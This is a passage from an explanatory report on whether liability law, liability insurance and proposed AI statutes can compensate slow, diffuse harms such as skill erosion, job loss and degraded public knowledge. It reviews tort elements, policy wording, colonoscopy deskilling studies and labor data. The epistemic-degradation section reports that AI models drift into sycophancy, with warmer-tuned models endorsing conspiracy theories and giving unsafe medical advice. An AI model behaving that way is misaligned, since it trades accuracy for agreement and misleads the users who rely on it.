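# AI liability and insurance rules and slow, diffuse harms

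## How liability law and liability insurance work

Liability law determines when a person or company that harms someone else must pay for it. Under a liability insurance contract, an insurer charges a fee and makes that payment for the policyholder. Lawmakers, insurers and campaigners have proposed rules that would make artificial intelligence (AI) companies pay for the harm their systems cause and require them to carry insurance so that they can afford to. The usual example is an acute incident, meaning a harmful event with a date, identifiable victims and a traceable cause, such as a cyberattack or a death. Other losses that people attribute to AI have none of these features. Workers may lose skills they no longer practice, entry-level jobs may disappear, and public knowledge may become less reliable. These harms are slow and diffuse, meaning that they build up gradually and spread over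 many victims, many causes or both. Whether liability law and insurance can cover them depends on what a claimant must prove and what an insurer has agreed to pay for.

### What a claimant must prove

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for damages. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges built most of it case by case, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains. Negligence, or carelessness, is a common tort, and a person suing for it must ordinarily prove four things.

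The first element is a duty: the defendant owed the claimant some standard of care, as drivers owe reasonable care to pedestrians. The second is a breach of that duty. The third is an injury of a kind that courts recognize. Bodily injury and property damage ordinarily qualify, but courts are more reluctant to hear negligence claims for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's own body or property. The last element is causation, which requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the result.

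Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless, which is hard to do. The best-known form is product liability, under which a commercial seller must pay for injuries caused by a product that was defective when sold, however careful the seller was. The claimant must still prove a recognized injury and show that the defect caused it.

Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, expect AI to trigger both kinds of liability and two more. One is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which covers unusual activities that stay highly risky even with reasonable care. The other is the rule that employers are liable for torts their employees commit at work, which courts could plausibly extend to AI agents acting for a user or a designer. Some basic questions are unsettled, such as whether an algorithm is a product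 or a service. They examine self-driving vehicles, where the typical loss is a crash; AI agents, where it is a botched task; and cybersecurity, where it is a break-in.

A claimant who wins receives compensatory damages, a sum meant to restore her to where she was. Compensation is one aim of tort law and deterrence is another. (Punishment is a third, which courts pursue through extra damages in egregious cases.) The economist Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, put the logic of deterrence into a short formula. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the size of the harm. The total cost to society is

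*x + p(x)h*

and the best level of care is the one that makes this sum smallest, where one more dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected harm. A strictly liable company that pays *h* after every accident faces the same sum as society does, so it chooses that level out of self-interest. The result depends on the company really paying. If victims cannot prove the cause, or courts do not recognize the loss, the second term drops out of the company's calculation and the incentive goes with it.

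### What the insurer promises

Most American businesses that insure against such claims start with a general liability policy. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wordings for the industry, has been the main author of the standard form since 1973, according to Colorado Lawyer's *Colorado CGL Coverage A Demystified* (2025). Under ISO's *Commercial General Liability Coverage Form* (2006), the insurer agrees to pay the sums that the policyholder becomes "legally obligated to pay as damages" because of bodily injury or property damage, and to defend the policyholder against lawsuits seeking such damages. A separate part covers specific wrongs, including defamation and invasion of privacy.

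Coverage depends heavily on the form's definitions. Bodily injury means "bodily injury, sickness or disease". Property damage means physical injury to tangible property or loss of its use, and the form states that electronic data is not tangible property. Colorado Lawyer notes that in Colorado, distress with no physical symptoms is not bodily injury, although one court found cover for a claimant whose distress came with nausea and recurring nightmares. Other types of policy, such as errors and omissions cover, insure purely financial losses.

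The harm must also result from an "occurrence", which ISO defines as an accident, including "continuous or repeated exposure to substantially the same general harmful ...". The standard wording can therefore cover some gradual injuries, such as an illness that a customer develops after years of using a toxic product. But if the policyholder knew before the policy began that the injury had started, the insurer does not have to pay for its continuation.

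The premium is the price of the cover. The city of Kirkland, Washington, paid $4,136 for a year of general liability cover for its neighborhood associations, according to AmGUARD Insurance Company's *Common Policy Declarations* (2024). Limits cap what the insurer pays, both for each occurrence and in total, however many people claim. A thousand victims of one occurrence therefore share one limit, and the insurer's duty to defend ends once judgments and settlements have used up that limit.

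Exclusions remove whole classes of loss from coverage. ISO's standard list includes harm that the policyholder expected or intended, sums due under workers' compensation laws, and most pollution. Insurers add more exclusions by attaching endorsements, which are short documents that amend the standard text. Kirkland's policy had further exclusions for asbestos, lead, health care services and designated professional services.

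ISO has revised the form again for policies written on or after October 1, 2026 in 48 jurisdictions, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Circular Tracker* (2026). Older editions still matter because a claim can fall under a policy that expired years earlier.

### Occurrence-based and claims-made policies

ISO publishes its general liability policy in two versions, which differ mainly in what triggers coverage (PropertyCasualty360, 2013). Under an occurrence-based policy, the insurer pays for harm that happens during the policy period, no matter when the claim is made. Under a claims-made policy, it pays only for claims made during the policy period or a short extension.

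The American Academy of Actuaries (2008) illustrates the difference with malpractice cover. Suppose a medical incident happens in July 2002, the clinic warns its insurer of a possible claim in 2004, and the patient demands money in 2008. If the clinic had occurrence-based cover, the insurer of 2002 pays, six years after its policy ended. If the clinic had claims-made cover, the insurer of 2004 pays where that year's policy accepts notice of potential claims, and the insurer of 2008 pays where a claim means a demand for money. In both cases the policy must have a retroactive date no later than July 1, 2002. (Incidents before the retroactive date fall outside a claims-made policy.)

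A clinic that had closed in 2005 would have no policy for 2008. Claims-made policies deal with this through extended reporting periods, known as tails. On the general liability form, the basic tail lasts 60 days after expiry for claims from unreported occurrences and five years for claims from reported ones, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Claims-made vs. Occurrence coverages* (2023). The policyholder can buy a tail of unlimited length, but must ask for it in writing within 60 days of the policy's end.

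When harm takes years to notice, occurrence-based cover suits the victims but leaves the insurer with long-tail liability, meaning claims that arrive years or decades after the conduct. Claims-made cover lets the insurer close its books sooner, and the policyholder or the victim bears the losses from harm discovered later.

### Moral hazard and the judgment-proof problem

Insurance can weaken the deterrence that liability creates, because a company that no longer bears the cost of its accidents has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counter it with deductibles (the part of each loss the policyholder pays), premiums based on each policyholder's risk, monitoring, and refusal to cover companies that ignore safety standards (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Trout, who works for a specialist AI insurer, argues that these measures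 can sometimes more than offset the moral hazard, so that insured companies cause less harm than uninsured ones would.

Liability law also works poorly when the company cannot pay. A defendant is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it might owe. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because $30,000 is the most he can lose. He will take too little care, and he may take up activities whose expected harm exceeds their benefit. He also has little reason to insure, because if he bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would cover losses that his victims would otherwise bear.

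Since people in this position will not buy enough cover voluntarily, the natural proposal is to require it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, works through the effect with a person who owns $100,000 and has a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm:

| | No insurance | Required cover of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to others | $10,000 | $10,000 |
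| What the person expects to pay | $1,000 in liability | $5,000 in premium |
| Reward for cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point | $100 | $500 |

The last row assumes that the insurer can see how careful the policyholder is and adjusts the premium to match. If it cannot, moral hazard returns, and Shavell finds that compulsory insurance may then do worse than barring people with few assets from the activity. The assumption looks doubtful for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that insurers cannot tell which models their customers run, how they govern them, or whether they have the safety controls they claim.

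Insurance mandates have a long history. Massachusetts required car owners to carry liability cover in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. The case for an AI mandate starts from the gap between possible damages and the money available to pay them. Weil and colleagues mention catastrophes costing hundreds of billions of dollars, such as the failure of an AI system that controls critical infrastructure, while OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance, according to CSIS. Weil and colleagues favor compulsory cover for certain uses. Trout wants a narrow mandate that covers catastrophes but not routine losses.

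### From injury to payment: an invented case

Suppose a small software firm sells a clinic an AI agent that merges duplicate patient files. On March 3, 2025, the agent deletes a patient's penicillin allergy from one file. A week later, a nurse who relies on the file gives the patient penicillin, and the patient spends nine days in hospital.

The patient sues the firm in October. The firm owed a duty of care to patients who would foreseeably depend on the records, and it breached that duty by releasing the agent without testing it on a copy of the data. Her injury is physical. The agent's log records the time of the deletion to the second, the nurse testifies that she checked the file, and a doctor confirms what the drug did. If the court treats the agent as a product, the patient can also argue that it was defective, without having to prove that the firm was careless.

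The firm has an occurrence-based general liability policy for 2025 with a limit of $1 million. It notifies the insurer, which hires lawyers, investigates, and in August 2026 settles for $400,000. The firm pays its deductible and the insurer pays the rest. Insurance addresses the judgment-proof problem because the insurer would still owe the money if the firm had gone bankrupt in the meantime. ISO's form preserves the cover when the policyholder becomes insolvent.

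Whether the insurer pays depends on the policy's wording. ISO's 2007 edition excluded all damages arising from corrupted electronic data. The 2013 edition, which the firm's policy uses, kept the exclusion but made an exception for bodily injury, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Comparison Of The 2007 ISO-CGL Forms With The 2013 ISO-CGL Forms* (2013). Insurers can remove that exception with an optional endorsement. Trischan's *Cyber and Data* describes the endorsement and gives the hypothetical example of an electrician who damages the data behind a piece of medical equipment and has no cover for the injured patient. Even with the exception, the clinic cannot recover the cost of rebuilding its files from the firm's insurer, because that loss involves only data. If the patient also sues the clinic, the clinic will turn to its malpractice policy.

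Coverage also depends on when the injury happened. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that since January 2026 insurers have been able to attach a standard exclusion for injuries arising out of generative AI. If the firm's 2026 policy has that exclusion, the patient still gets her settlement because she was injured in 2025. A patient hurt the same way in March 2026 would have an equally strong case but could collect only from the firm's own assets.

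### Five conditions for payment

The clinic's patient meets every condition that stands between a harm and a payment. The argument that liability and insurance miss slow, diffuse harm is that such harm fails each of them:

1. The harm fits the statute. A claimant who relies on an AI law must have suffered what that law defines as harm. The patient can avoid the issue by suing under ordinary negligence law. Where a statute speaks only of deaths or large-scale damage, a gradual loss of skill falls outside it.
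2. The loss counts as an injury. An allergic reaction plainly does. A graduate who never gets a first job has suffered at most a pure economic loss, and a public that has become worse informed may contain no individual with a claim.
3. The claimant can trace the loss to a defendant. The patient has a log. A writer whose abilities fade over six years may have used several AI products, changed jobs and grown older.
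4. The claim comes in time. The patient sued within seven months. Legal deadlines for suing can run out before a slow loss is even noticeable.
5. The money is there. The defendant needs insurance that covers the loss, or enough assets to pay without it.

If any one of these conditions fails, the victim goes unpaid. Slow harms can still meet them. Asbestos diseases took decades to appear, yet they led to lawsuits and insurance payments on an enormous scale. An insurance mandate directly affects only the fifth condition. The insurer promises to pay what the policyholder legally owes, so if a claim fails any of the first four conditions, compulsory insurance pays the victim nothing.

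## Skill erosion, job loss and degraded knowledge: definitions and evidence

Whether a slow harm can meet those conditions depends on its kind and on how well researchers have measured it. Three kinds dominate discussion of gradual harm from AI. Skill erosion is a decline in a person's unaided ability after relying on AI, or a failure to acquire the ability. Labor displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or entry-level openings because AI does the work. Epistemic degradation is a decline in the reliability or diversity of shared knowledge, or in people's capacity to judge it. The evidence varies considerably in quality, and very little of it concerns identifiable victims.

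### Four properties of slow, diffuse harm

"Slow" covers two properties that often but not always occur together: gradual build-up and a delay before the harm shows. A large dose of radiation takes moments to receive and may cause cancer decades later. A translator whose commissions dwindle month by month suffers a gradual loss with no delay, because she can see it in her accounts. Delay is therefore common in slow harms but not essential. "Diffuse" also covers two properties, many victims and many causes, and either one is enough for a harm to count as diffuse.

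All of these are matters of degree, but rough answers are enough to separate the AI harms from others that resemble them:

| Harm | Builds up gradually | Shows only later | Many victims | Many causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic reaction after an AI agent deletes a medical record | No | No | No | No |
| Asbestos disease in a workforce | Yes | Yes | Yes, each with a diagnosis | Usually few |
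| Data breach | No | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| One faulty model in use at thousands of firms | No | No | Yes | No |
| Skill erosion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labor displacement | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemic degradation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Latent disease comes closest. Asbestos disease develops over decades and has many victims where thousands of workers breathed the same dust, so it meets the definition. But each victim is eventually diagnosed with a named disease on a known date, and the illness often has few possible causes. When someone's mental arithmetic weakens, there is no diagnosis, and the cause could be a calculator, a phone, a chatbot or her age.

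A data breach happens at a particular time, and the company knows whose records it held, even if the breach exposes millions of people and the company takes months to notice.

The failure of a widely used model is harder to classify, because people often discuss it alongside slow harms as a "systemic" risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science for governments, note that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread to every product that depends on the model. The difficulty with such a failure is the size of the losses, which could be enormous. They would also be sudden, and engineers could probably trace them to a single supplier, whereas it is hard to find out that a slow harm happened, whom it affected and why.

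*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) uses a similar scheme, borrowed from Louis Pauly, to sort risks by their complexity and the time horizon for responding to them. Private insurers do best with simple risks, where victims are easy to identify and losses easy to count. Tran puts financial losses from chatbot errors in that class. Complex, fast-moving risks such as a financial crisis at least give governments an urgent reason to cooperate. Complex risks that unfold slowly, such as environmental degradation, have no workable insurance market and don't create that urgency.

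Bengio and colleagues observe that private firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, as Shavell's formula would predict.

### Harm to people and harm to society

The four properties describe how a harm unfolds but not who suffers it, which matters because a lawsuit normally needs a claimant. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, defines harm as the wrongful setback of an interest and distinguishes three kinds by who holds the interest. Her example is a facial recognition system that misidentifies people of color. Each person the system wrongly flags suffers individual harm, and the collective harm to all of them is the sum of those individual harms. Societal harm goes beyond that sum because everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

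Smuha's categories do not depend on whether a harm is sudden or slow. The system may flag someone in a second and harm society by doing so. Skill erosion is slow, but it can be entirely individual, if a surgeon loses a technique and nobody else is worse off. Epistemic degradation is the most clearly societal of the three AI harms, because even a voter who never uses a chatbot is affected by the decisions of voters who do.

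Smuha also explains why individuals seldom bring cases that would protect a societal interest. People may not know that an AI system has harmed them, or may be unable to show the causal link (she calls this the knowledge gap problem). The harm to each person may be too small to justify the expense of a challenge (the threshold problem). People may also accept a practice in exchange for a personal benefit (the egocentrism problem). This last problem fits skill erosion well, because a student who has a chatbot write her essay benefits immediately, while any loss of skill comes later.

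Her remedy draws on environmental law, where European legislation gives people rights to information, participation and access to justice without requiring them to show a personal injury. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that European AI rules still leave a gap of this type because they address technical risks, illegal content and individual harm but not the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

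Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a related distinction between two ways AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt and typically caused by a superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust until an otherwise manageable shock causes a collapse.

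The accumulative hypothesis overlaps with slow, diffuse harm, but the two differ. Some of Kasirzadeh's smaller disruptions, such as cyberattacks, are acute incidents, and only the weakening they add up to is slow. A slow harm can also matter without ending in collapse. For example, a profession can lose a skill while the society around it carries on. The hypothesis does suggest a possible problem for liability law. If years of erosion leave a system fragile and one modest failure then brings it down, the lawsuits will probably concern the failure, because it has a clear date and an identifiable defendant. Bengio and colleagues consider whether individual losses could add up and cross a threshold for society as a whole, and call this possibility highly speculative.

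### Skill erosion among doctors

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* sets out the types of skill erosion that medical writers distinguish, following Berzin and Topol. Deskilling is the loss of an ability a person already had. Never-skilling is the failure to develop an ability because AI does the work through which a learner would have acquired it. In mis-skilling, a person absorbs the system's errors and becomes competent in the wrong thing.

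The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four endoscopy centers in Poland. In late 2021 they introduced an AI system that helps doctors detect growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) measured how well the doctors performed without it. They used the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one cancer or adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

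Nineteen doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, took part in the study. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145, but nobody can identify the roughly 39 patients who make up the difference.

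Detection of the more dangerous growths did not change much. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination was 0.062 before and 0.063 after, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after.

The study was observational, and its critics have proposed other explanations for the fall. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and tired or hurried doctors might miss more. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suspects that doctors' habits changed instead. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find, and that the two groups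 of patients differed. However, the later group contained more men, in whom doctors find adenomas more often, so the change in sex ratio should have raised detection.

The Hospitalist reports that in the study's second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with AI, which is also below the 28.4% they had managed before the system arrived. In randomized trials, the same type of tool raises detection. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which the rate was 36.7% without AI and 44.7% with it. If the doctors had merely become dependent on the AI, we would expect them to do at least as well with it as they had before it arrived. The data fit two explanations. The doctors' own searching may have deteriorated so much that the AI could not make up the difference, or something else at the clinics, such as the workload, may have lowered detection both with and without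 AI.

Even a real decline might not be a harm. In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may be reallocating skill, spending less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses and that trials were now needed to establish whether the effect was real.

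A Norwegian trial has since tested the idea with a different design. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. For experienced doctors the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before AI.

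This is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish finding. The statistical uncertainty for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors were using AI on some patients but not on others during the same weeks, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade once the AI is gone. If so, it would be a problem for a hospital that uses AI every day, but would be hard to describe as a lasting injury to the doctor.

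Okumura and colleagues followed colonoscopies over three years and found that unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors also improve with practice over three years, which could mask a loss of skill. In the summer of 2026, Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* reviewed the wider literature on AI and clinical reasoning. Its only direct evidence of lost unaided skill came from the Polish study, and Sánchez concluded that such work does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

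The colonoscopy research shows at most an effect on a group and does not identify who suffers the harm. The Polish study had too few examinations to assess each doctor separately. In the Norwegian study, which reported individual figures, six doctors got worse between the first phase and the last, five got better and two stayed the same. Chance alone could produce that pattern, especially since some doctors performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. Affected patients are even harder to identify, because a missed adenoma looks exactly like a clear result until it grows.

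A loss of skill may also stay hidden for as long as the AI works. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist who commented on the Polish study for the Science Media Centre, suggests that a hospital could suddenly lose its AI support, perhaps through a cyberattack, and find its doctors performing worse than they did before it adopted the AI. The slow harm would then become visible during a sudden failure, and a court would have to decide how much of the damage came from the loss of skill and how much from the failure itself.

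### Skill erosion among students

Never-skilling is in some ways easier to study, since researchers can give AI to some classes and withhold it from others. It is harder for students to notice in themselves, because they have no earlier performance to compare with. Several trials reported in 2026 tested for the effect and produced conflicting results.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) cites three earlier studies in which students given generic chatbots or centrally designed AI tools performed worse. One is a randomized university trial of AI tutoring built into courses (Liu and colleagues, 2026).

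For their own trial, Li and colleagues recruited 42 instructors who taught 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analytics. The instructors designed their own AI tools, including practice tutors, simulated clients to interview, and coaches that asked questions instead of giving answers. Li and colleagues randomly assigned classes to use the tools immediately or a term later, then compared results, mostly from supervised paper exams, with those from the same courses in earlier years. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). They put the effect of a typical school intervention at about 0.10.

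Li and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier negative findings to who designed the tools. Most of their instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, while other trials gave everyone the same generic tool. This explanation is plausible, but their trial was too small to compare designs, so it cannot confirm it. Other evidence points in the same direction. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested AI help within a mathematics practice program in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026). They found the most encouraging results on a delayed test when the AI was part of a routine that required students to master each exercise, though even those gains were only marginally significant. Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025 that generative AI "without guardrails" can harm learning in high school mathematics. *StudentBench* (2026) compared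 AI tutors with human tutors and with no tutoring, and found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school.

The trials support the claim that some AI tools, used in some ways, leave students worse off than classmates without them, but not the general claim that AI stops people learning. Random assignment provides a comparison that is missing in everyday life, so the trials identify the effect on the group fairly well. They do not identify which students were harmed, because a student in a class whose average fell cannot know what she would have scored without the tool, and she may be one of those it helped.

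These trials also last weeks or terms, while the worry is that skills erode over years of unsupervised use. Evidence on everyday use is weaker. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a critical thinking questionnaire. But the participants rated themselves, and people who dislike effortful thinking may use more AI. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than those who wrote without AI. People using a labor-saving tool can be expected to put in less effort during a task, and this is little evidence of what they could do without the tool a year later.

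### Labor displacement

Job loss is better documented than skill loss. Governments count workers, employers keep payrolls, and online marketplaces log every job a client posts. The measurements still conflict, mainly because they cover different groups.

Researchers have found little evidence of job loss across whole economies. Bengio and colleagues report that studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI, or its use of AI, and overall employment. "Exposure" means that AI could technically perform or assist with some of a job's tasks. By one estimate, about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed, so exposure alone can't be used to predict whether a job will disappear.

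Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, however, reported in 2025, using American payroll records, that employment had fallen among workers in their early twenties in the occupations most exposed to AI. Bengio and colleagues describe several studies showing that, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, employment in these occupations has declined for people early in their careers but held steady or grown for older workers. British firms highly exposed to AI have slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

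These findings are compatible because job losses among a small group of young workers can be too small to detect in a study of the whole economy. If young workers in exposed occupations made up 2% of a country's workforce and a tenth of them lost their jobs, total employment would fall by 0.2%, or not at all if firms hired experienced staff instead. Even the 0.2% fall could easily be lost in ordinary monthly variation.

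It is less certain that AI caused the decline among young workers. ChatGPT appeared in the same year that American interest rates began to rise and technology firms started to reverse their pandemic hiring. Comparing younger and older workers in the same occupation removes only part of this problem. A slump in the occupation should hurt both groups, but firms that need to save money often stop hiring junior staff before they dismiss anyone. Most studies also use exposure to AI as a proxy for its use, because they lack data on which employers have adopted it and for what. If some highly exposed firms barely use AI, the comparison is less informative.

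AI's effect on jobs is easier to see in online freelance work, because clients can switch to AI quickly and the platform records what they do. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study found that demand for skills AI can replace, such as writing and translation, dropped sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. Freelancers are unusually easy to replace, so these results may be a better guide to the direction of change elsewhere than to its size.

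A count of lost jobs can mislead, because the freelance studies also show the same technology creating work for programmers. Bengio and colleagues note that earlier waves of automation caused serious hardship for displaced workers before wages rose for many people in the longer run. The people who gain later may not be the ones who were displaced. Within an occupation, the effect depends on which tasks AI takes over. When it automates the expert parts of a job, more people can do the work, so employment tends to grow and pay to fall. Automating the routine parts leaves a job that demands more skill, with pay that tends to rise and fewer positions. Beginners usually learn on the routine parts, so this second pattern would fit the decline in junior hiring and would connect job loss with never-skilling.

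The evidence on labor displacement therefore establishes a decline in some groups, defined by age and occupation, but AI's share of that decline is disputed. Some individual victims can be identified. An employee who loses her job has a termination letter, and her employer may even say that software is replacing her. But if a firm would have hired a graduate in a world without AI, neither she nor the firm knows that she lost the job. Whether the law recognizes a loss in either case is a separate question. The studies show no economy-wide effect, but this is weak evidence that there will be none, because they all date from early 2026 or before. AI agents have become much more capable since, and American workers were adopting AI quickly even then, with the share using it rising from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025.

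### Epistemic degradation

No dataset tracks public knowledge the way payroll records track jobs, so researchers have measured parts of the problem: how accurate AI output is, how people respond to it, whether it makes ideas more alike, and what happens to the places where people used to share what they knew.

AI errors are well documented. AI systems invent facts and tend toward sycophancy, which means giving answers that match a user's stated views at the expense of accuracy. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard tests. A company that makes its product more pleasant could therefore make it less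 truthful without noticing.

To show that inaccurate answers leave the public misinformed, one would need to know whether people believed them, whether they later corrected the mistake, and what they would have consulted instead. A chatbot that is wrong one time in ten might leave people better informed if they would otherwise have relied on a neighbor's guess or a page of advertising. Bengio and colleagues list benefits including clearer explanations of medicine and science and more constructive discussion of divisive topics.

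Experiments on how people respond to AI come closer to measuring harm. In one with 2,784 participants, people checked an AI system's suggestions in a labeling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. In another, participants wrote with a chatbot that favored one opinion, and both their texts and their views shifted toward that opinion. Effects like these could matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of users, but the experiments cannot show whether the shifts last, or whether they cancel out when different systems favor different opinions.

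They may not cancel out if the systems lean the same way. Bengio and colleagues note that models from separate developers seem to process information in similar ways. Users' ideas can also converge simply because many people take suggestions from the same source. In a 2024 experiment, Doshi and Hauser found that writers who received ideas from AI produced stories that readers rated more highly than those by unaided writers, but that were more similar to one another. No participant was worse off, and the only loss was in the variety of the whole collection, so the experiment is a small, clear example of what Smuha means by a harm that does not reduce to harms to individuals.

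Something similar may be happening to knowledge-sharing sites. An answer on a public forum stays online for the next programmer with the same problem, while a chatbot's reply is seen only by the person who asked. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported in 2024 that after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow, the main forum for programmers, fell relative to Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. The comparison makes AI a likely cause, but the consequence is less clear because it depends on whether the lost posts contained knowledge that people can no longer find elsewhere, including from chatbots trained on the forum's earlier answers.

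University grades are a more everyday case of shared information. Employers rely on them to show what a graduate can do. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, argues that AI can make grades less reliable by doing the work that earns them. Students who did their own work would also lose out, because their grades would no longer set them apart, but none could point to a mark that was wrong.

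Epistemic degradation would matter most across society as a whole, where measurement is weakest. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy when people use AI, little access to records of real conversations, and few studies that follow the same users over long periods. Bengio and colleagues conclude that methods for detecting society-wide effects are lacking altogether. The experiments show effects on groups of participants, in a laboratory task or a set of short stories. The evidence so far shows neither a measured decline in what the public knows nor an identifiable person who is worse off because of one.

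## What AI liability laws and bills count as harm

A person who sues under a statute must first show that it covers their loss. Since 2025, lawmakers, campaigners and AI companies have written roughly a dozen laws, bills and drafts on harm from AI, and these cover very different losses. One proposal applies only when an AI model has caused harm on the scale of 100 deaths, while another would let a single person sue over lost income.

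Most of these texts are American, and few are law. The Trump administration has rejected new safety rules and prefers to rely on lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough, because courts have few precedents on who pays for the acts of an AI agent. Several proposals would leave ordinary tort law in place, so a loss outside their definitions of harm may still support a negligence claim.

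### Three invented claimants

Three invented cases, one for each kind of slow harm, help to test the definitions.

A radiologist reads mammograms for six years with an AI system that marks suspicious areas. She then applies to a clinic that doesn't have the system. When the clinic tests her without AI, she misses cancers she would once have found, and it withdraws its job offer. She has lost a skill and therefore a salary, but she has not injured a patient.

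A translator has worked for the same agency for eleven years. The agency starts using a language model for first drafts, and the model translates well. The agency cuts her hours twice and then lays her off.

A town of 18,000 people has lost its newspaper. Residents get local news from chatbots and from websites full of AI-written articles, some of which misreport council votes. People no longer know which reports about the town to believe, and the council wants to sue, but no resident can point to lost money or an injury.

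### Laws and bills with a catastrophe threshold

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a model bill in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. The bill, by Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make it an abnormally dangerous activity to develop and release the most capable AI models. Their developers would be strictly liable for "catastrophic harm", which means any of the following:

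- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness in 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of any "model or asset" whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economic stability, public health or safety
- more than $1 billion in property damage over any 12 months.

Under the proposed ARCH Act, deaths and injuries would count whether they arise from a single event or from the "cumulative operation" of one developer's models over any 12 months. The bill would cover only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, and it would exempt businesses and people who only use a model. A victim would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could not argue that its model had acted on its own.

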